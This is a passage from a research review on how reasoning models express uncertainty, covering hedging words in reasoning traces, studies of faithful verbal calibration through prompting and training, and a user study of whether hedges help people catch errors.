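Six hedges and two checks give a ratio of 2, and six hedges and five checks give 1. A trace without hedges scores 0.

Models differ in how they voice doubt, so each one gets its own word lists. The researchers first asked four models, five times each, for words that people use when uncertain and words for testing an answer. They kept the words that most runs and most models agreed on, and narrowed each list to ten with a text-embedding model, which turns words into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together. Next, they collected 90 traces from the model under test and took every phrase of one to three words that occurred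 in at least nine of them. For each phrase $g$, they compared its vector with the centres of the two lists:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\mathrm{verify}}) - \cos(g, c_{\mathrm{hedge}})$$

Phrases with a high value went on the checking list, those with a low value went on the hedging list, and the rest were discarded. The cut-offs were set by hand for each model, and changing them by up to 50% moved the average AUROC of the ratio by as much as 12.6 points.

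The full SELFDOUBT score adds the model's stated confidence $V$, after putting both measures on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

$$s(T) = z(-\mathrm{HVR}(T)) + z(V)$$

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of reasoning questions, nearly all with fixed answer options. The average AUROC for correctness was 0.79 for SELFDOUBT, 0.75 for either the ratio or stated confidence alone, and 0.74 for semantic entropy from ten samples. Combining stated confidence with trace length gave 0.78, which was not significantly worse than SELFDOUBT. The table averages each model's AUROC over the three sets.

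| Model | Ratio | Stated confidence | SELFDOUBT | Traces without hedges | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 50.9% | 94.8% |
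| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Adding the hedges to stated confidence made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b and Claude. The ratio helped most where stated confidence was poor, as in Qwen3 4B and Gemini, though Gemini's 57.1% comes from only seven traces.

Traces without hedges were the most informative, since 96.1% of them ended in a right answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies roughly 75% for traces with hedges, so a hedge is only a mild warning. Some of the contrast may reflect differences between models, because Claude and Grok supplied 60% of the traces without hedges. Pandey and colleagues rechecked the 54 wrong answers in the traces without hedges and blamed only eight on clear mistakes by the model. Counting only those eight as wrong would raise accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. They didn't recheck the hedged traces, where the same kinds of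 marking errors would also have lowered the score.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar link between correctness and the probabilities of single words. At the start of a paragraph, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. In QwQ-32B, the link was clearest for "alternatively", at 17.8% in traces with wrong answers and 7.8% in those with right ones. The words linked to correctness hardly changed between three sizes of the DeepSeek model but did change with the training method, which fits the idea that using them is a learned habit.

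Both studies compare traces across questions of different difficulty. As with probes, the hedges may therefore predict errors only because they reflect how hard a question looks.

### Doubt after the answer has settled

If "wait" expressed doubt about the answer, it should become rarer once the model has settled on one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located that point in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer at once and recorded its confidence $p_i$. The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

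$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

If the confidence after four successive sentences is 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises most. The change is usually abrupt, and in gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained probes to find the boundary from activations. A probe reads the activations at the last token of each sentence and of recent sentences, then labels the model's state as no guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. The forced answers supplied the training labels. Two "final guess" labels in a row count as a detection. On a set of mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the boundary too early in 6% of traces and never missed it, but it found the exact sentence in only 27%. The Gemma probe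 missed the boundary in 25% of traces.

Scalena and colleagues then compared the share of sentences that opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" before and after the boundary found with forced answers. The shares were similar, and no word shifted in the same direction in all three models. Much of the text comes after the boundary. Gemma often reached it within the first 13 to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

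These later doubts had little effect on the answer, partly because of how the boundary is defined. It marks the rise to the model's final answer, so a "wait" that led to a different final answer would normally fall before it. The similar frequency is better evidence against treating the words as reports of confidence, because the models voiced doubt about as often when their measured confidence was high. Internal confidence may still have some influence, since Cheng and colleagues made "Wait" more likely by steering models towards low confidence. But a model may also write the word out of habit when it is confident.

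Hwang and colleagues distinguish two uses of "wait" by whether the word comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, it tends to introduce a new idea or a revision, and after the jump, a recheck of a decision already made. Counting "wait" without regard to its position combines the two uses.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same four families. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten confidence classes. The reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in a reported 33 of 36 comparisons. The paper's full tables show four exceptions, not three, and the figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical on every dataset, so one set is probably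 a copying error. The overall pattern is still convincing. On TriviaQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for the ordinary version, and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.675. Their accuracy was nearly the same.

To find out which parts of the reasoning helped, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit traces from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, then asked the DeepSeek model again for its answer and confidence.

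| Trace given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, so the hedges had been lowering its stated confidence. They did so as text the model had already written, so the effect is weak evidence of introspection under Lindsey's criterion of internality. Exploring alternatives mattered more than the hedging words, since removing that exploration worsened both measures.

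The higher AUROC without hedges is surprising. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the model using mostly two scores, 95% and 65%, and usually giving the higher one to right answers. GPT-4.1 may also have added knowledge while editing. In one printed example, it changed a statement that the model doesn't recall any Swedish or Norwegian orders named after an elephant to a statement that there are none. If GPT-4.1 made such changes more readily when the claim was true, the edited traces would separate right answers from wrong ones better than the originals.

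### Trace hedges and internal confidence

Gani and colleagues directly compared the wording of traces with internal confidence. For single reasoning steps, the decisiveness of the wording correlated at 0.445 with confidence from token probabilities, 0.210 with a measure that also uses activations, and 0.163 with sampling consistency. As with whole traces, the correlation was strongest for token probabilities, which reflect phrasing as well as confidence.

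They also compared two ordinary chat models with versions fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the change on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from token probabilities | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.68 |

Llama's wording became far more hesitant while its measured confidence rose slightly. Qwen's confidence fell, but much less than the decisiveness of its wording. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers rescaled token probabilities to run from 0 to 1, but the fact that Llama's wording and confidence moved in opposite directions does not. Both models seem to have copied DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style without the uncertainty that might have gone with it.

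Hedges in traces are a moderate predictor of correctness for six of the seven models in the SELFDOUBT tests and a weak one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They are a poor guide to internal confidence in the open models where researchers have compared the two. Question difficulty could explain both findings if models hedge more on hard questions regardless of their confidence in the particular answer. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

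### What a reader of the answer misses

Gani and colleagues give an example in which QwQ-32B considers whether a sentence about powers of attorney overrules an earlier legal decision. In the trace, the model writes that it is uncertain because it has no details of the earlier case. It then writes, "Wait, but maybe the prior holding didn't address this exact scenario", and later that it doesn't know. Its final answer explains that the sentence states a legal principle and correctly concludes, without a hedge, that the answer is "No".

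The trace has an average decisiveness of 0.565. The model's internal confidence is 0.676 by token probabilities and 0.880 by sampling consistency, so the wording expresses more doubt than either measure indicates. The model was prompted to express its confidence while reasoning, which may have produced some of the doubt.

Someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn that the model didn't have the earlier case. In the answer, the model mentions that the sentence refers to no earlier decision, but gives this as a reason for "No" rather than as a gap in what it could check. A lawyer who knew the case was missing could look it up. Someone who read the whole trace would know this, but might also distrust a correct answer because of doubts that the model's own samples hardly support.

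## Prompting and training models to hedge faithfully

Developers can try to get a model to express its uncertainty in its answers by instructing it to hedge, showing it samples of its own answers, or training it. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that developers should try this. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge doesn't count as one.

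### Honest doubt instead of refusal

They argue first that models are poor at picking out their own errors. In the studies they reviewed, models' confidence separated right from wrong factual answers with an AUROC of mostly 0.70 to 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by refusing doubtful questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Few developers accept such losses, so most models answer nearly everything and state their errors as facts.

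Hedging gives a model an alternative to answering flatly or refusing. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Refusing all 100 questions loses the 60 right answers, and asserting all 100 answers presents 40 errors as facts. Adding "probably" to each answer keeps the right ones and warns the reader that any answer could be wrong. To do this, the model only has to detect that its confidence is 60%, which Yona and colleagues consider possible in principle. It doesn't have to identify which answers are wrong.

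The reader, however, now has to check 100 answers or accept 40 errors. This works well for a film's release date, which takes seconds to look up, but poorly for a claim the reader can't check. The example also assumes that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time, which faithful calibration does not guarantee.

A faithful model can still be confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) concede that a model trained with their method may still mislead users with faithful hedges if it is misinformed.

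This is a serious problem for weaker models. Liu and colleagues measured how well sampling consistency matched correctness on their ten datasets. Llama 3.1 8B was right 31% of the time, and its consistency had a Brier score of 0.33, where lower is better. Stating 31% for every answer would have scored $0.31 \times 0.69 = 0.21$. Consistency may still have ranked the answers usefully, but perfectly faithful hedges from this model, taken at face value, would have been less accurate than giving the same 31% every time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistency scored 0.15, while stating the model's overall accuracy for every answer would have scored 0.17. Faithful hedging is therefore more useful in models whose confidence already predicts whether they are right.

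### Instructions that ask for self-awareness

Prompting leaves the model unchanged. *MetaFaith* used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write three kinds of system instructions that draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The first kind told the model to reflect on its confidence in intermediate thoughts before answering. The second described it as an agent that is very good at sensing its own uncertainty, and the third added examples of hedging language to that description. There were 20 instructions of each kind, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single wording.

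The third kind worked best, raising a model's average cMFG (the 0-to-1 score for faithful calibration) across the ten datasets by up to 0.24 over a plain request to hedge. Twelve other prompting strategies, such as worked examples, personas and permission to use filler words, had raised the score by at most about 0.08 on three question sets. Human raters preferred the new answers to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

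The researchers tested whether the talk of self-awareness mattered by removing it and keeping the examples of hedges. The table shows cMFG on PopQA's obscure factual questions. Ranges cover the instructions written by the two models.

| Model | Plain request | Examples of hedges | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
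| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The self-awareness text raised every model's score, but the examples alone produced about half to four-fifths of the gain. No score is above 0.75, the score a model would get by using the same medium hedge in every answer. The prompts may therefore have made the models hedge more without making their hedges track their confidence much more closely. Consistent with this, Liu and Cohan found that a prompt praising the model's self-awareness made its hedges less distinct from one another.

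*MetaFaith* reports that the instructions largely preserved accuracy. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, the instructions lowered accuracy from 31% to 28% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 51% for Qwen3 8B.

### Showing a model its own answers

A single hedge gives little information about the alternatives. In the film example, a fuller answer would be "most likely 1987, possibly 1989, with a small chance of 1990". In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write such summaries. They developed a score that measures how far a summary is from the actual distribution of a model's answers, and checked the score in experiments and studies with people.

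The models failed to describe the spread of answers they might give, whether they reasoned first or were trained for the task. They succeeded when the researchers sampled several answers and put them in the prompt. The difficulty was therefore in producing the description from whatever their activations contained. Some of the spread may not exist in a single run, because a model computes probabilities for one token at a time and never lists the complete answers it might have given.

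Feeding a model's sampled answers back to it is a practical way to inform users of its uncertainty, but it requires generating every answer several times. It isn't introspection, because the information about uncertainty comes from the sampled text, and a different model could write the same summary from the same samples.

### Training on hedges that match consistency

In 2022, Lin and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could learn to state its confidence after an answer, using phrases such as "high confidence". They based the training targets on how often the answers were right. Most later training methods also aimed to match stated confidence to accuracy.

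Eikema and colleagues took their targets from sampling consistency instead. Their method needs no correct answers, only a list of questions and the model itself:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
3. Look up the matching hedge in a table based on how people read such words. "Likely", for example, covers 0.55 to 0.70.
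4. Add the hedge to the answer and fine-tune the model on the result.

For the film, an answer of "1987" agrees with five of the other nine answers, or 0.56, so it becomes "It is likely that the film came out in 1987". "1989" agrees with two, or 0.22, and gets "unlikely". The single "1990" agrees with none and gets "impossible". The model trains on all ten reworded answers, so it should learn to hedge without changing how often it gives each year.

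The researchers trained three open models on 5,654 PopQA questions. In one version, another model worked the hedge into the sentence, and in the other, a fixed phrase such as "It is likely." followed the answer. The table shows cMFG on new PopQA questions.

| Model | Untrained, no request | Untrained, asked to hedge | Hedge in the sentence | Hedge after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
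| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The 13-billion-parameter model did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions, at 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points when the hedge was in the sentence. The mix of answers it gave to each question hardly changed.

A score of 0.78 is only just above the 0.75 for a constant hedge, but this model's hedges ranged from "impossible" to "certain". If it had used the same mix of hedges at random, it would have scored about 0.63, assuming each hedge is assigned the middle value of its band. The training therefore taught the model to match hedges to consistency.

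Some of the gain over the untrained models comes from the scoring. The GPT-5 judge's examples used the same table of hedges as the training data, and when the researchers tried a different table, they changed the examples to match. The trained models were therefore scored using the table they had learned, while the untrained models used their own wording.

The hedges can also read very strangely. The trained 13-billion-parameter model called its own answer "impossible" on 34% of the PopQA questions and "almost impossible" on another 20%. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it wrote that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. A person would take this as a denial, or as an answer to a different question. The hedge is supposed to convey that Elsley is the model's leading guess and that it would often name someone else. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would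 be just as faithful and much clearer.

All three models also scored lower when the hedge came after the answer than when it was in the same sentence. In the printed examples with the hedge in the sentence, it comes before the name, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director". The model may already have settled on Allen when it writes "very likely", or it may write the hedge first and then choose a name that suits it. A hedge after the answer has to fit a name the model has already written. Eikema and colleagues suggest that hedges inside the sentence are easier to learn because they sound more natural, which could also be true.

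### A preregistered failure

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage, using a preregistered procedure and stopping rule. Gemma answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each. The target percentage rose with the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, to keep false answers out of the training data.

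That filter ruined the experiment because it left 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model could satisfy almost every example by always writing 95%. After training, 98.4% of its scores were at the top of the scale. The scores' AUROC for correctness fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rule, the project should have stopped.

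Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, including 729 that Gemma had got wrong every time. The AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets rather than practice with the format. The filtered examples had contained almost no doubt, which is evidently why the model hadn't learned when to express it.

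The rescued model still almost always wrote either 5% or 95%. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so it had learned a useful yes-or-no judgment but not a graded one. Accuracy stayed low at 49.7%. A probe on a middle layer of the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.837, so even the improved scores carried less information than the activations. The rescue was an unplanned analysis of one model, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory.

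Despite the title, the targets measured how many samples were correct, not self-consistency in the sense that faithful calibration requires. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, the target was 5%, whereas a faithful score would be close to 100%. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli gives for ten samples is also not a fair ceiling, because counting correct samples requires the answer key, which nobody has when a user asks a new question.

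### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make stated confidence more faithful. Their model writes a confidence score after every sentence. It produces a group of responses to each question, which the method also uses to estimate how consistent each sentence is. The reward combines faithfulness, correctness, factual calibration and the right format. Training reinforces each response according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average, a difference called the advantage.

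The new element is a second judgment. The researchers ask the model how faithful its confidence scores were, then compare its estimate with the truth. If $c_i$ is the stated confidence in sentence $i$ of a response with $N$ sentences, and $g_i$ is its sampling consistency, the true value is the share of sentences on which the two differ by less than a threshold $\tau$:

$$F_{\text{gold}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|c_i - g_i| < \tau\,\bigr], \qquad Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

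$F_{\text{pred}}$ is the model's own estimate, and $Z$ is 1 when that estimate is exactly right. Now let $f$ be the part of the reward that comes from faithfulness and $o$ the rest, with $\bar f$ and $\bar o$ their averages over the group. The advantage becomes

$$A = (o - \bar o) + \begin{cases}(f - \bar f)(1 + Z) & \text{if } f > \bar f\\ f - \bar f & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a response has two sentences and only one of its scores is close enough, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.5. A model estimate of 0.5 makes $Z$ 1 and doubles the faithfulness advantage. An estimate of 0.9 makes $Z$ 0.84 and multiplies the advantage by 1.84. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no such increase, however accurate the model's estimate.

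The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets with cMFG\*, the revised faithfulness score. The ordinary version in the table used the same rewards without the factor of $1 + Z$.

| Model | Training | cMFG\* | Accuracy | Brier score of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With self-judgment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
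| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | With self-judgment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The advertised gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, while Llama gained 9%. Most of Qwen's improvement was on tasks unlike the training questions, where ordinary training worked poorly. On PopQA, self-judgment raised Qwen's score from 0.75 with ordinary training to 0.85. On HaluEval's task of spotting false statements, it raised the score from 0.20 to 0.82.

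It is less clear why the extra factor helps so much. An estimate has to be badly wrong to change the factor substantially, since even an error of 0.5 gives a $Z$ of 0.75 and a factor of 1.75. In practice, the formula nearly doubles the faithfulness advantage of every above-average response, so some of the benefit may come from the heavier weight on faithfulness rather than from better self-judgment. The comparison with ordinary training doesn't separate these two effects, but testing a constant factor such as 1.8 would.

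The choice of training questions also mattered. The researchers had each model rate how well its hedges matched its confidence, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they trained Qwen on randomly chosen questions instead, it still scored 0.76 for faithfulness, but its accuracy fell to 23%.

The untrained scores are a less reliable baseline because they measure hedges in words, while the trained scores in the table measure confidence stated as numbers. The untrained scores may also use the older version of cMFG. Qwen's untrained average includes a score of 0.07 on a set of school science questions, which seems to result from empty bins. Without that dataset, the average would be 0.59.

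Llama's results again show that more faithful scores aren't necessarily a better guide to correctness. Self-judgment made its stated scores more faithful than ordinary training did, but its consistency predicted correctness less well (a Brier score of 0.26 against 0.20). A model can also earn the reward either by reporting its consistency more accurately or by changing its answers so that their consistency is easier to predict. Eikema and colleagues checked that their training barely changed the mix of answers, but here the ten-point rise in Llama's accuracy shows that the answers did change.

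### Whose report the hedge is

The trained models write numerical scores in their answers. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then uses a few suitable phrases for each score to rewrite the answer with hedges instead of numbers. This rewriting barely changes faithfulness, which falls from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and stays at 0.83 for Qwen. Human raters preferred the rewritten hedges to those from Eikema and colleagues' method in at least 95% of comparisons on naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit with the context.

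If the finished answer reads "The film probably came out in 1987", Gemini added "probably" based on a number that Llama generated, without any access to Llama's internal state. The word can be faithful to Llama's confidence only if the number was. Gemini's role doesn't matter when judging whether the system's hedges are reliable, but it does when judging whether Llama has learned to use hedging words, because Llama was never rewarded for its choice of words.

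In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) measure a model's confidence from outside instead of using the model's own report. For example, their system can sample 20 answers and count how many share the most common meaning. It adjusts the result to match past accuracy, then searches a list of hedges for those that readers would take to express about that level of confidence. A separate model then rewrites the answer to include one of them.

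The system represents each hedge by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1, so that it can record disagreement between readers as well as their average. In the film example, six matching answers out of ten would give Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.6. If answers with that level of agreement have been right only 45% of the time, the system lowers the mean to 0.45 and might change "probably 1987" to "possibly 1987". This brings the hedge closer to how often such answers are right, but moves it further from the model's own confidence.

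Yeh and colleagues nevertheless call one of their goals faithfulness. They use the word for how little a reader's belief has to change on learning whether the answer was right:

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\alpha + \beta)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(S^{*}\,\|\,S\bigr)$$

Here $S$ is the curve for the hedge, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $S^{*}$ is the same curve updated with the outcome, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The sum $\alpha + \beta$ is larger when readers agree, so the penalty for a wrong answer is largest when they all took the hedge as a sign of confidence. A model that faithfully reports a false belief scores badly on this measure, so the reported improvements of up to 66% concern factual calibration. Three small language models simulated the readers.

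### Training scores and markers on correctness

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained two kinds of signal on correctness. One is a confidence score $p$ after the answer, with a reward of $2p - p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the same as

$$r = y - (y - p)^2$$

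The model earns a point for being right and loses the squared error of its stated confidence $p$, as in the Brier score. If its chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - p^2$, which is highest when the model reports its true chance, $p = q$. The biased reward models, by contrast, favour high confidence scores whatever the answer.

The other signal is a fixed marker that the model writes during its reasoning when it is unsure. A right answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If $q$ is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is $7q - 2$ without the marker and $3.5q$ with it, so including the marker is better when $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. The reward therefore trains the model to use the marker when its answer is likely to be wrong or only slightly more likely to be right than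 wrong, regardless of the model's internal state as it reasons.

Both methods helped flag wrong answers. The trained score's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its Brier score was 0.166, compared with the 0.23 that a constant guess would get at the model's accuracy of 36%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The marker appeared in 58.7% of wrong answers after training, up from 38.0%. Accuracy also rose with marker training, from 17.7% to 28.5%, probably largely because the model learned to finish with a proper answer line nearly every time, up from 59% of the time.

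A score at the end can help a user or program decide whether to trust the answer, while a marker in the middle can trigger a search before the model gives its final answer. In a test where low confidence triggered a search for documents, using the trained score gave 41.6% exactly correct answers with a search on 48% of questions. Using the marker gave 40.9% with a search on 61%. Searching on every question gave only 28.4%, although some of the two signals' advantage may come from the training itself.

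### Reading a state or judging a question

A model could do well in all these tests by learning what kinds of question it answers inconsistently. Yona and colleagues recognise that training might teach a model to sound uncertain without reflecting its actual uncertainty, for example by always hedging when a question contains a rare name. They also point out that training examples go out of date, because the right hedge depends on what the model knows, and further training changes that. If a model has since learned a fact, an example that teaches it to answer "I don't know" trains it to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

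Some results make it unlikely that the models learned only a crude shortcut, such as hedging when a question contains a rare name. The self-judgment training used questions about obscure people and works, yet the models also became more faithful on mathematics. Training on mathematical word problems instead gave an average of 0.80 or 0.81 across the same ten datasets. A rule about rare names wouldn't transfer between these subjects, but a general sense of how hard a question looks might.

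Eikema and colleagues' examples bear on this more directly, because their trained model hedges differently on different answers to the same question. Asked repeatedly who directed *Anything Else*, it called Woody Allen "certain" or "very likely" and a far-fetched alternative "almost impossible". If it were judging only the question's difficulty, it would hedge both answers the same way. But another model that knows about films could also tell that Allen is the more plausible name, so the examples don't show that the hedge depends on this model's own confidence. Cacioli's training had only one target per question and gave the model no reason to compare answers. He warns that the model may have learned surface features of questions that Gemma always or never gets right.

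Guo and colleagues compared their models' activations before and after training. Learning to state a score left the geometry of the activations almost unchanged, while learning the marker altered the later layers. They conclude that training a model to state a score sharpens a signal it already had. However, that signal could be an estimate of difficulty.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would take a model trained to hedge, find a film whose date it gives inconsistently, and teach it the date through further training on statements without hedges. They would also teach it other facts in the same style, to check whether this training made it hedge less in general. If the model's hedging tracks its internal confidence, it should stop hedging about this film but continue to hedge about others. If it has learned to write "possibly" when answering questions of this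 kind, it should continue to do so even though it now gives the same date every time.

### Whether the hedges help people

Even a hedge that accurately reflects a model's state is useful only if people act on it sensibly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle task in which a human helper described pieces to GPT-4.1, which chose and placed them. The 210 participants took the helper's role, read the model's message about each move, and decided whether to accept the move or step in. Most participants could not see the board.

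Each participant saw one version of the messages. In one version, the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they used the model's own uncertainty. They separately asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that each piece was the intended one, and added a hedge when the entropy of those probabilities exceeded 1.34 nats, roughly the entropy of a choice among four equally likely pieces.

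| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message describing the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped them notice mistakes, and well-placed hedges helped much more. Assuming people still accepted 57% of the wrong moves without a hedge, they accepted only about 16% of those with one, so they clearly took the hedges seriously.

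That willingness became a drawback when the hedges came from the model's entropy. On the moves in the study, the model's stated probabilities were no better than chance at separating right from wrong, so the hedges failed to flag many wrong moves and cast doubt on many right ones. Given that only 36% of the moves were right, people who saw these hedges would accept about four fewer wrong moves and about seven fewer right moves per 100 than people who saw descriptions alone.
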